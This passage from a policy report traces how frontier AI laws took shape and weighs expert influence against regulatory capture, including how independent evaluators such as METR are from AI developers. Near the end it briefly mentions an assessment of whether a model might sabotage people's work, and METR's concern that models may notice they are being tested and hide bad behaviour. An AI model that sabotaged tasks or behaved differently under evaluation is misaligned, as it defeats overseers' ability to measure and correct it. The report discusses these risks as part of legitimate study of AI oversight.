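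Lake then compared each cluster with the Commission's 2020 White Paper, which was an early policy outline, and with the final Act of 2024. The clusters focused on industry and innovation showed the largest drop in similarity from the White Paper to the Act, and the one focused on technical governance showed the smallest. Lake attributes this to "institutional filtering", in which a demand survives when lawyers can turn it into an enforceable duty, regardless of who made the demand.

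This is a useful warning against assuming that the best-funded groups always win, but the thesis can't establish who caused what. Lake acknowledges that doing so would require process tracing. Some of the result probably comes from comparing different kinds of document, since any statute contains more about enforcement than a policy outline does. The method also measures emphasis, so a group that wants strict oversight and one that wants very little can look alike. It coded only about 9 per cent of sentences, and Lake accepts that it may miss demands written in precise legal language, which are the ones a drafter could most easily copy.

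Lake argues that the pattern was already present in the Commission's 2021 proposal, but the comparison includes only the White Paper and the final Act. The consultation also took place before ChatGPT was released, so it is a poor guide to the later fight over general-purpose models.

*The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, examines that fight. Wang used process tracing to study why EU lawmakers held out for strict rules until June 2023, despite heavy lobbying by large American companies, and then gave way by December. Wang attributes the change to smaller European firms, especially France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha. They had better access to their own governments, seemed more credible and shared the EU's interest in technological independence. France, Germany and Italy then pushed for lighter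 rules.

The sequence fits Wang's explanation, and the failure of the earlier American lobbying is evidence that pressure alone wasn't enough. But the French and German governments had their own reasons to want successful AI companies, and might have changed position without being asked. Wang relies mainly on official documents, company papers and news reports, which aren't enough to establish what those governments would otherwise have done. Google and Microsoft also got lighter rules, so crediting everyone who got what they wanted would mean crediting them too.

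Wang summarises three other studies. Jonas Tallberg and colleagues used consultation data to measure what companies and other groups wanted from the Act, not their effect on it. Francesca Palmiotto traced how protection for fundamental rights rose and fell as the Act moved between EU institutions. That helps locate the decisions, but identifying the outsiders who influenced them takes more evidence. Ronit Justo-Hanani attributed the EU's digital reforms to competing interests, EU institutions and domestic preferences, in an article published in 2022, before the negotiations that settled the Act.

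### Records that would settle the open steps

The missing evidence on SB 53 is mostly private correspondence, and California law protects much of it from disclosure. The state's Legislative Open Records Act opens committees' bill files to the public but exempts legislators' correspondence and preliminary drafts. The Public Records Act similarly exempts the governor's correspondence. It covers the University of California, which employed some of the working group's authors, but not Stanford or Carnegie, which are private.

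| Record | Question it could settle | Who could release it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsors' draft clauses, 2023–2025 | Did they supply the duty or only comment on it? | The sponsors |
| Wiener's drafting requests to the Legislative Counsel | When did his office decide to restore the duty, and from which text? | Wiener |
| Correspondence with the governor's administration, summer 2025 | Who asked for the audits to go, and for "comply with" to come in? | Wiener or the governor's office |
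| Berkeley authors' emails with legislators and sponsors | Did the sponsors see or influence the report before publication? | The university, subject to exemptions |
| Early versions of Anthropic's July 2025 proposal | Did the company and the bill's drafters exchange text? | Anthropic |
| Complete letters in the committee files | Did anyone request wording that the analyses left out? | The committees |

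Interviews with staff could fill some of the gaps, though people tend to remember their own part best. The sponsors' drafts would probably resolve the most uncertainty for the least effort, since the groups can publish their own files. A draft from before 8 July 2025 with the same unusual wording as the amendments would be nearly conclusive evidence that the wording came from the sponsors, unless Wiener's staff had sent it to them first.

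## Epistemic-community theory and its rivals

Process tracing can show how a clause got into a bill, but it takes a broader theory to explain why lawmakers in different places turned to much the same small set of specialists. Peter Haas's theory of epistemic communities is the obvious candidate, since it concerns networks of experts who advise governments on problems that officials don't understand. Rival theories explain the same events by political alliances or by the power of the regulated companies, and they fit some of the evidence better.

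### Haas's theory and the ozone case

Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members may come from several disciplines, but they share four things:

- values, which give them a reason to act;
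- causal beliefs about what produces a problem and which policies would affect it;
- standards of validity, meaning their own criteria for what counts as knowledge in the field;
- a policy aim, which they presumably pursue because they think it will make people better off.

Haas thought that governments often don't know their own interests on complex new problems, whereas many theories of international politics assume that governments bargain over interests they already know. After a shock, leaders may not even know which policy would help them stay in power, and their usual procedures may stop working. They then ask specialists what causes the problem and what each policy would do. Their answers can rule out some options and change what the leaders want. If the specialists also take posts in the relevant agencies, their influence can outlast the crisis.

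Haas noted that some officials consult experts to get support for a policy they have already chosen, or to have somebody to blame if it fails. He left open whether the experts are right, because his theory is about their influence. But he argued that members of an epistemic community, unlike an interest group, would withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined their causal beliefs.

Ozone protection is one of the classic cases. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, released chlorine that destroyed ozone high in the atmosphere. In 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported large ozone losses over Antarctica. Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), which draws on more than 35 interviews, describes a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials who gathered the evidence,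 took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped both develop their policies. Most importantly, the network influenced the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, which changed the choices facing other governments and companies. A chart of the network, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, shows members at universities, NASA, the State Department and the British Antarctic Survey.

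*The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) gives companies a larger role in the ozone case. Because the problem lent itself to a technological solution, the companies that could develop the technology were central. Even in the theory's best-known case, scholars disagree about how much credit the experts deserve.

### Does AI safety have the four traits?

Researchers often apply Haas's label loosely. Dunlop's *Epistemic Communities* (2011) found 638 works that cited Haas's article, but few of them identified a community by all four shared beliefs. Most used the term for any group of experts who give policy advice.

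Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI safety has become an epistemic community. They studied four sites where its members meet or produce knowledge: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In their account, overlapping groups interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), the long-term future and existential risk have merged into one community that sustains itself by recruiting people and producing research. Its members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives them a continuing say in debates about AI.

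Ahmed and colleagues provide useful evidence about how people enter the field and come to agree. But they define an epistemic community by its shared values and ways of producing knowledge, so a group could meet their definition without having a common policy aim. They also studied a much larger population than the evaluators, governance researchers and bill sponsors who worked on frontier AI law, so each of Haas's traits needs to be checked in that smaller network.

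The groups at the centre of the network have fairly similar values. The evaluators and AI safety groups all give high priority to preventing catastrophes. Economic Security California Action, which focuses on inequality and corporate power, was more an ally than a core member.

Shared causal beliefs are easier to find. The two 2023 papers, company frameworks, the EU Code and, less strictly, SB 53 all reflect the belief that tests can reveal at least some dangerous abilities and that developers should match their safeguards to the results.

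Standards of validity are the weakest of the four. Auditors had no settled standards when California considered requiring audits, and Anthropic's biology tests were inconclusive about risk. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded a pilot sample of ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations properly. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28 per cent, which would still be low for a field whose results may be used to decide whether a product is safe to release.

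It is debatable whether this disqualifies the network. Haas required only that members share internal criteria for judging knowledge. His father, the political scientist Ernst Haas, also required them to profess belief in tests of reality from outside the group. AI evaluators come closer to meeting the son's looser standard.

The network clearly had a common policy aim in 2023, when METR hoped that voluntary frameworks would prepare the way for regulation. Most members still want published frameworks and tests, but they now disagree about audits, federal preemption and who should be able to stop a model. There was also a division of labour, in that the groups with the strongest claim to technical expertise mostly did not lobby for SB 53. METR, GovAI and Apollo Research, for example, were not among its registered supporters.

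Haas's theory allows for some of this disagreement. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) describes the American experts behind nuclear arms control as several factions that had common ground against their rivals, and they still had a large effect on policy.

Nobody has yet applied Haas's withdrawal test to the network. Members have revised particular rules, as Anthropic did with its replication threshold, but none of the advocacy groups is known to have dropped a bill because the evidence for it had weakened. This may only be because the evidence has mostly supported their position as models have become more capable.

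### When experts persuade

Having the four traits does not guarantee influence. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross 2013) condenses earlier research into five conditions under which experts are more likely to persuade governments. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) applies these conditions to AI researchers, engineers, students and campaigners, using examples from 2013 to 2019 such as the campaign against autonomous weapons and staff protests at Google. The table's last column applies them to the laws that came later.

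| Condition | Belfield's view of the AI community in 2020 | Frontier AI laws since 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The issue is uncertain and politically important | Met, and likely to remain so | Met |
| Experts have access to decision-makers | Met in companies and governments | Met in Wiener's office, the safety institutes and the EU drafting groups |
| Experts act early or in a technical phase | Met, but likely to become harder | Met in 2023 and in the EU drafting; less so in later fights over preemption |
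| Their coalition is more cohesive than its rivals and has high standing | Mostly met; future cohesion uncertain | Partly met; allies split over Anthropic's draft bill |
| The field has good data, and the experts' aims fit existing institutions | Mostly met | Partly met; SB 53 fitted company practice, but test standards were unsettled |

Belfield expected the window for influence to shrink, but not close, as the issue became less new and more political. He was right that it would become more political, as rival political committees were spending money on it by 2026. But new model abilities also kept raising questions that officials could not answer alone, and Belfield had said this might keep the window open.

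Cross thinks a professional group's cohesion matters more than earlier scholars realised, because officials tend to trust professionals who publicly agree with each other. SB 53 is only weak support for this. Its backers were fairly united, but the bill required much less than SB 1047, whose sponsors had also been united. The 2026 federal bills would be a better test because the experts publicly disagree about them.

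In *Existential Risk*, a William & Mary thesis, Kalish (2025) asked why the AI safety movement did not gain lasting influence in the United States or China between 2015 and 2024. Kalish found that the movement had many attributes of an epistemic community but lost out to great-power competition. In Washington, early interest under President Biden gave way to political division and pressure to deregulate. Chinese officials supported AI ethics principles but put ideological conformity and national security first.

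The finding is about national governments, and Kalish finished the thesis in April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law. U.S. states have no armies or foreign policy to protect, so they may have been freer to listen to experts. Competition still came up in Sacramento during the fight over SB 1047. Kalish's result fits Haas's view that the distribution of power limits how far experts can influence a government.

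### What the rival theories predict

The rival theories all include a role for experts in making these laws. They differ on why the experts' ideas succeeded, and so on what a researcher should expect to find.

| Theory | Why some ideas succeed | What it predicts here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epistemic communities | Uncertain officials trust experts | Experts matter most early, and their advice changes with the evidence |
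| Advocacy coalitions | Lasting alliances outdo their opponents | The same allies return after a defeat and give up details before core beliefs |
| Boundary organisations | Go-betweens answer to both scientists and politicians | They produce documents both sides can use, and fail if either side stops trusting them |
| Honest brokers and issue advocates | Experts either widen the choice of policies or argue for one | In a dispute over values, each side uses expertise to support its own policy |
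| Material capture | Industry has money and political support to offer | Rules protect established companies or cost them little |
| Information capture | Companies control information or swamp officials with it | Officials rely on the companies' own measures and categories |
| Cultural capture | Officials identify with industry people or admire them | Officials adopt the industry's outlook without being paid |

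Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the advocacy coalition framework to explain policy change over a decade or more. A coalition can include legislators, officials, campaigners, researchers and companies. Its members share basic beliefs, coordinate their actions, and will trade away minor points to protect those beliefs. The framework describes the passage of SB 53 better than Haas's theory does. Wiener, Encode and Economic Security California Action returned after the veto and got the published safety document by giving up shutdown rules and audits. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies also returned, with many of the same objections.

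The developers fit this framework less well, because OpenAI and Anthropic both seem to choose their allies one bill at a time. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and endorsed Illinois's audit law in 2026. Anthropic supported SB 53 alongside Encode, then wrote a federal bill that Encode's general counsel attacked.

The two theories can also describe different stages of the same process. Dunlop summarises James Sebenius's argument that an epistemic community starts as a "natural coalition" of believers and must bargain with others to become a "winning coalition". Evaluators and governance researchers supplied most of the concepts in 2023, and a broader alliance then secured the votes.

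The political scientist David Guston used the term boundary organisation for a body that works between science and politics and answers to both. METR plays a similar role between developers and governments when it tests unreleased models and turns the EU Code into a template for companies. Governor Newsom's working group also partly fits, because both sponsors and opponents of SB 53 quoted its report. But Guston's theory has only two sides, science and politics, while AI policy also involves the developers, who own what the scientists study and are the companies the politicians want to regulate.

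Roger Pielke's distinction between honest brokers and issue advocates classifies experts more than it explains who wins. An issue advocate argues for a particular policy, while an honest broker sets out a wider range of options. Encode is an issue advocate. The working group endorsed no bill but recommended a general approach, so it falls between the two. METR argued for responsible scaling policies in 2023, which makes it an advocate on that subject, though its test reports are mainly factual.

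### Three kinds of capture

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) uses the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition of regulatory capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. This definition is too broad to help much here, because it would cover a nonprofit that persuades a legislator to make a law stricter. The narrower definition requires that the industry gain at the public's expense. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that a rule can match what one group wanted without that match establishing capture.

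In his classic 1971 account of material capture, George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and use it for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors. SB 53 fits that prediction poorly, because its main duties fall on the largest companies and spare smaller rivals, and most of the organised industry opposed it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues more broadly that in recent decades technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to shut out competitors. It adds that an AI regulator would also face pressure from many groups that AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors and media companies.

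Companies can also gain by keeping regulation weak, and Stigler's emphasis on barriers to competition can distract from this. SB 53's loss of audits and its lower penalties may be examples of such gains.

In 2010, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described information capture, in which a company can gain an advantage by submitting so much technical material that officials and other groups cannot keep up. Frontier AI also has the opposite problem: outsiders have too little information. *Law Proofing the Future* points out that policymakers know they lack expertise and ask for it from dominant companies, which have a stake in the advice they give. California's working group, for example, relied on developers' own test results.

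James Kwak, writing about financial regulation in 2013, added the idea of cultural capture. Regulators, he argued, may come to share an industry's views because they see its people as members of their own group, look up to them, or know them socially. The shared careers and co-authored papers in AI safety would create many opportunities for this kind of influence.

Cultural capture is hard to tell from an epistemic community because both theories predict a close network of people who think alike. The best evidence comes from cases where the experts' stated beliefs and the companies' interests conflict. SB 1047's sponsors kept its audits despite industry opposition, and in 2026 Encode, AVERI and a LawAI researcher publicly criticised Anthropic's draft. Those groups, at least, had not simply absorbed the developers' views. But we can learn little from such disputes about assumptions that everyone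 in the network shares, such as the idea that a company should write its own safety framework.

### What experts and public comments reveal about company influence

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 paper on capture in American AI policy. The experts worried most that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals. They described several channels of influence:

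| Channel | Interviews that raised it, of 17 |
| --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, or influence over research | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

These numbers measure how many experts thought of a channel, which gives an advantage to channels that are easy to see, such as lobbying. They still make it hard to treat capture and expert influence as opposites. The experts named agenda-setting most often, and it is also what Haas expected epistemic communities to do best. Developers' employees helped write the 2023 papers that put frontier AI on the agenda, and an observer could reasonably have counted that as either capture or expert influence.

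In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of the information-capture argument using comments from 40 dockets (files for proposed rules or requests for information) at ten federal agencies. They kept 2,664 comments after removing short, duplicate and unreadable submissions. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared types of commenter, holding comment length constant.

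| Commenter | Citations compared with a business comment of equal length |
| --- | --- |
| University | 2.4 times |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times |
| Individual | 0.6 times |

Businesses supplied less evidence than every other kind of organisation, and they mostly cited websites. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the business rate, which suggests that companies leave the legal argument to their associations, as most large developers may have done with SB 53.

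Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. That seems right for citations, but Wagner was concerned with volume, and comparing comments at equal length removes much of the difference in volume. The team also left out supplementary attachments, such as reports, where a company might put its most technical material. A developer can also describe its own systems in great detail without citing anything.

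One study found that commenters' citations of their own organisation's work were concentrated more in a few organisations than in any one sector. Of 779 commenters, 38 made 55 per cent of these citations, and those 38 included 13 civil society groups and ten businesses. So a small set of nonprofits can narrow the evidence that officials see, just as companies can.

Their use of Pielke's terms is less convincing. They class civil society groups as honest brokers because these groups cite many kinds of source, but a group can do that while supporting a single bill. They did not record which policies each comment supported.

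### From federal comments to state bills

Federal agencies collect comments through a different procedure than the one that produced SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to invite comments on a proposed rule and consider them before it decides, and most agencies post the comments online. A state legislator can ignore every letter about a bill and can take wording from a private draft that never reaches a public file.

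The comments are good evidence of how different organisations argue on the public record. They could also suggest what to look for in letters to California committees, such as whether developers again cite less than universities do. But they can't show what a bill's sponsors told Wiener or why the audits disappeared from SB 53.

Even at the federal level, Tran and colleagues could not measure whether the evidence changed anything, partly because many of the dockets never led to a rule. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may discuss a comment mainly to protect its rule in court. New York might eventually offer a closer comparison if its Department of Financial Services uses its new power to write AI regulations and publishes the comments it receives.

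### Expertise that depends on access

Haas's theory best fits the events of 2023 and the EU Code. Officials faced a new problem, a small network had already worked out some concepts, and the officials adopted those concepts or appointed members of the network to write the rules. The theory explains less about the later American bills, which depended mainly on how much industry would tolerate and what a governor would sign.

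The larger problem for the theory is how experts get their knowledge. In Haas's account, experts draw power from their control over knowledge. The ozone scientists could study the atmosphere without DuPont's permission. James Lovelock, who detected CFCs in it with equipment he had designed himself, deliberately worked outside the large scientific institutions. An AI evaluator can test a released model with much the same independence. But to test an unreleased model, or one that a company uses only internally, the evaluator needs the developer's permission, and the developer can usually decide how long the tests last and what the evaluator may publish.

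The network's shared causal beliefs therefore rest partly on evidence that the regulated companies selected. This doesn't make the evaluators' findings false, and a developer that shares an embarrassing result gives outsiders real knowledge. But the selection weakens Haas's test of withdrawal, because experts can't change their minds over an anomaly that a company has never shown them. Capture theory explains this dependence on the companies better than Haas does, even if every evaluator is honest and refuses the companies' money.

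A law can change the terms on which evaluators get access to AI models. SB 53 leaves those terms to the developer, while the EU Code sets minimum terms for the companies that sign it. If evaluators' reports on the same companies become noticeably more critical under the Code, that would suggest that voluntary access had been limiting what the evaluators knew. The comparison would be imperfect because the models will also have changed.

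## Were the groups independent of developers?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the leading AI companies slow down together and let outside evaluators work in their offices, with badges and company laptops. He named METR as a suitable evaluator. Critics replied that METR was too close to Anthropic for the job. They had already made much the same criticism of the groups that helped turn company policies into law.

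### The charge that safety groups serve Anthropic

David Sacks, a technology investor and formerly President Trump's AI adviser, answered Amodei that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column by Erick Erickson, quotes this reply and adds a commercial motive. Erickson argues that a large company can absorb the fixed cost of audits and a start-up can't, and that the nonprofits advising a future regulator would depend on the same donors who own shares in Anthropic. On this view, Anthropic would gain protection from rivals, especially from Meta's open models. (Erickson discloses that Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column.)

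Sacks had made a broader charge in October 2025, two weeks after California enacted SB 53. He wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed the company for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Amodei replied a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company had no reason to harm them. He also said SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, which is true of the law's main duties.

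Sacks was at least partly right about the investors. METR receives donations on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs Jaan Tallinn's giving. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, although Erickson's column gives that role to Dustin Moskovitz. Eric Schmidt also invested in that round, according to Anthropic's announcement, and his foundation, Schmidt Sciences, is another METR donor. METR's donor list doesn't include amounts, so it doesn't show whether METR could operate without money from these two sources.

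The commercial part of the charge is weaker. Erickson complains that Amodei's essay omits product liability, which would cost Anthropic money. But in 2024 Anthropic offered to share liability for catastrophes that other people caused with its models. Its head of federal affairs also says, in the reply Mowshowitz quotes, that the company's draft federal bill preserves state liability law.

*Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) makes a similar charge about organisations that warn the public about AI. As with Open Philanthropy's grants, a shared donor does not show that the money changed anyone's views.

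The investor Marc Andreessen had offered a theory behind these charges in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). During Prohibition, Baptists supported a ban on alcohol for moral reasons and bootleggers grew rich from it. Andreessen thinks people who sincerely fear an AI catastrophe are the Baptists and executives who want a government-protected cartel are the bootleggers. His firm invests in AI companies, so he also has money at stake.

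If Andreessen is right, the independence of the safety groups matters less than Sacks thinks, because sincere advocates of regulation (the "Baptists") can help the companies that profit from it (the "bootleggers") without taking their money. Proof that METR or Encode was completely independent would not refute Andreessen's argument, and a critic would need to look at who gains from each law.

### Whether catastrophic risk crowds out other harms

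Some critics object to the problem these groups chose to work on. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West lead the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. In *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon* (2023), they argued that far-off existential threats were getting too much attention and AI's present effects too little.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it is less relevant to a drafting group, which has limited time and can only make a company assess so many risks.

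The EU Code offers some support for AI Now on that point, since its drafters made assessing large-scale discrimination optional but kept assessing catastrophic risks mandatory. The American bills show less sign of a trade-off. Hashim reports that both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft expressly leave state child-safety laws in place. Encode campaigns on both child safety and catastrophic risk.

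Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies can use safety work to weaken oversight. For example, a company can adopt encryption or synthetic data, present it as protecting privacy, and then claim that its practices fall outside existing privacy rules. They say evaluations and alignment techniques can also direct regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

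The history of SB 53 partly fits this argument. Voluntary frameworks did not prevent a law, and METR had said in 2023 that they should not substitute for one. But the law that grew out of them lets each company write its own framework. Someone drafting a law without having read a responsible scaling policy might have started from what the state should require.

Jacob Metcalf, in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), argues that rules built around safety are especially open to capture. This could happen with frontier AI because somebody has to decide what counts as safe, and the people best able to measure it work for developers or need their permission. Economic regulation can be captured too. Erickson's example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could fly which routes and in 40 years never approved a new trunk airline.

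### Objections from AI safety researchers

People who do worry about catastrophe have also criticised the approach. Siméon Campos, who runs the French nonprofit SaferAI, published *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* in October 2023, a month after Anthropic's first policy. In established risk management, an organisation first decides what likelihood of a given amount of harm it will tolerate, then checks whether its safeguards keep the risk below that level. Anthropic's policy set thresholds for what a model could do, but not for the acceptable probability of disaster. Campos thought the policies did less than the name "responsible scaling" implied.

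Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended responsible scaling policies (RSPs) the same month in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that a demand to stop AI development immediately has little chance of success and no clear condition for starting again. If a company commits to stop when a particular test result appears, he argued, governments and the public can hold it to that commitment.

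Later events have supported Campos's view better. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026, when keeping it was becoming expensive. But the drafters of the EU Code tried numerical risk targets, his proposed remedy, in their second draft and removed them from the third. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, so a numerical limit may be less strict than it looks.

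The other objection from people in the field concerns METR. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No." METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties, such as having lived with or dated the people they were auditing, would have to withdraw.

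Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks is misleading, because a bank can't tell its supervisor to leave.

METR concedes much of this. It wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its arrangements with four developers were "not designed to provide robust accountability", and that its work depends on strong relationships with companies. It nevertheless stands by its conclusions. The main disagreement is therefore whether an evaluator without authority is still worth having, and METR's published record gives some reason to think so.

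### Five kinds of independence

The critics mean several different things by independence, and a group can have one kind without another. Each kind suggests its own test of dependence:

- **Money:** the group would have to cut its main work if a developer, or people whose wealth is tied to one, stopped paying.
- **Access to models:** the group can't do its main work without permission that a developer can withdraw.
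- **Careers:** its staff have recently worked for a company they judge, or hope to work there soon.
- **Control over publication:** a developer can block or change its findings.
- **Ideas:** the group can describe the problem and its solutions only in terms that suit developers.

| Group | Money | Access | Careers | Publication | Ideas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | No company cash; free tokens; some donors are Anthropic investors | Dependent for unreleased models | Some staff from developers; one in job talks with Anthropic | Developers can redact non-public information | Helped to create responsible scaling policies |
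| GovAI | Large grants from a funder whose founder invested in Anthropic | Little need | Founder, Allan Dafoe, went to Google DeepMind | No known veto | Helped define frontier AI in a paper with OpenAI staff |
| Center for AI Safety | Large grants from the same funder | Little need | Director advised xAI | No known veto | Its lobbying arm backed frameworks, plus liability and a state agency |
| Encode | Denies funding from Elon Musk; donors otherwise poorly documented | Little need | No known tie | No known veto | Presented SB 53 as putting company commitments into law |
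| Secure AI Project | Donors poorly documented | Little need | No known tie | No known veto | Same case for SB 53 as Encode |

The blanks in the last two rows should not count as a clean record. Reporters and bloggers have examined METR far more closely than they have the Secure AI Project, and METR has also told them more.

None of the five groups is known to depend on a developer's money. Independence is harder to judge when donors own shares in a developer, and the size of their gifts then matters. Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, provides a useful disclosure in its *Independence and Transparency Policy*: 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees. Readers can see from these figures that losing the Anthropic donors would hurt Transluce.

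### Who can change METR's findings

METR is least independent in its access, and the terms of that access also affect what it can publish. Those terms have changed over the past two years.

| Assessment | What the developer could do | What limited the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's GPT-5, 2025 | Review and redact the report before publication | METR told readers about the review |
| AI agents inside four companies, February–March 2026 | Leave the project silently; redact its own non-public information | No company could veto the public report |
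| AI research at Anthropic, October 2026 | Redact any non-public information | METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them |

Lucas Sato of METR said the GPT-5 report left out details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and thought such a review was reasonable for a document that was never meant as formal oversight.

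The redactions in the latest assessment were much more serious. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. That may well be true, and an evaluator who leaked such information could make the race more dangerous. But readers of the public version have to trust METR's judgement, because most of the evidence needed to check it is missing.

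METR also censors itself to some extent. In the four-company report, it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Leaving out a claim you can't defend is ordinary good practice, but METR gave its relationships with the companies as part of the background to such decisions, so it may have been less strict about weak claims in a company's favour.

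Even so, METR publishes its disagreements. METR (2026) reviewed a February report in which Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found weak reasoning in several places. It also thought Anthropic's alignment tests might have missed bad behaviour, because a model can notice that it is being tested. After Anthropic revised the report in March, METR published its reviews of both versions and told readers to use the first review, which kept its original criticisms public.

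METR's most awkward finding for Anthropic came in November, two weeks before the company's shares began trading. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. METR could reach this conclusion because Anthropic had invited it in and given it so much private information. That access made METR both more useful as an evaluator and more dependent on Anthropic.

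The same work produced the clearest career conflict. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) found that one evaluator on the Anthropic assessment had been talking to Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman cites the disclosures section of METR's report, so METR appears to have told readers about this. He also points to Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to the report that covered OpenAI. METR says its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest. A field with few qualified people will always have some conflicts, but an evaluation group could still take anyone discussing a job with the company off the assessment.

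### When the groups fought developers

A group that depends on a company is likely to be reluctant to damage it. Three public conflicts since 2025 offer some evidence of how reluctant these groups are.

In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. OpenAI was in a lawsuit with Elon Musk over its plan to change its corporate structure, and Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the plan. That October, Calvin wrote on X that OpenAI wanted his private communications with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, and he accused the company of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. NBC News found at least seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas, including The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies.

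Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had chosen to take a side in the case, so it was reasonable to ask who was funding it. Calvin said Musk was not funding Encode. OpenAI's question about independence was fair, since Musk owns a rival developer, xAI, but answering it didn't require a nonprofit lawyer's private messages with legislators about pending laws. Joshua Achiam, who worked on OpenAI's mission, said publicly that the subpoenas didn't seem great and that saying so might risk his career.

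The subpoenas burdened Encode, which is strong evidence that it was independent of OpenAI. They are almost no evidence about its relations with Anthropic, which was supporting the same bill at the time. The dispute over Anthropic's draft federal bill in October 2026 is better evidence of those relations. Calvin was one of the draft's harshest critics, and within days Anthropic promised to rewrite its preemption language. Encode has therefore publicly opposed both leading developers and won a concession from one of them, which makes it hard to describe as a front for either.

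The third conflict was the most hostile. On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, *The MisAnthropic Statement* declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that the company considers dangerous, using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The Center for AI Safety organised the statement, according to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), and the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to the center. The center's own *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) instead describes it as having joined a coalition.

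The signatories had little else in common. They included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute; Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible; and Émile Torres, a prominent critic of the philosophy behind much AI safety work. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had written about undisclosed company ties among AI policy authors, also signed, as did Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute.

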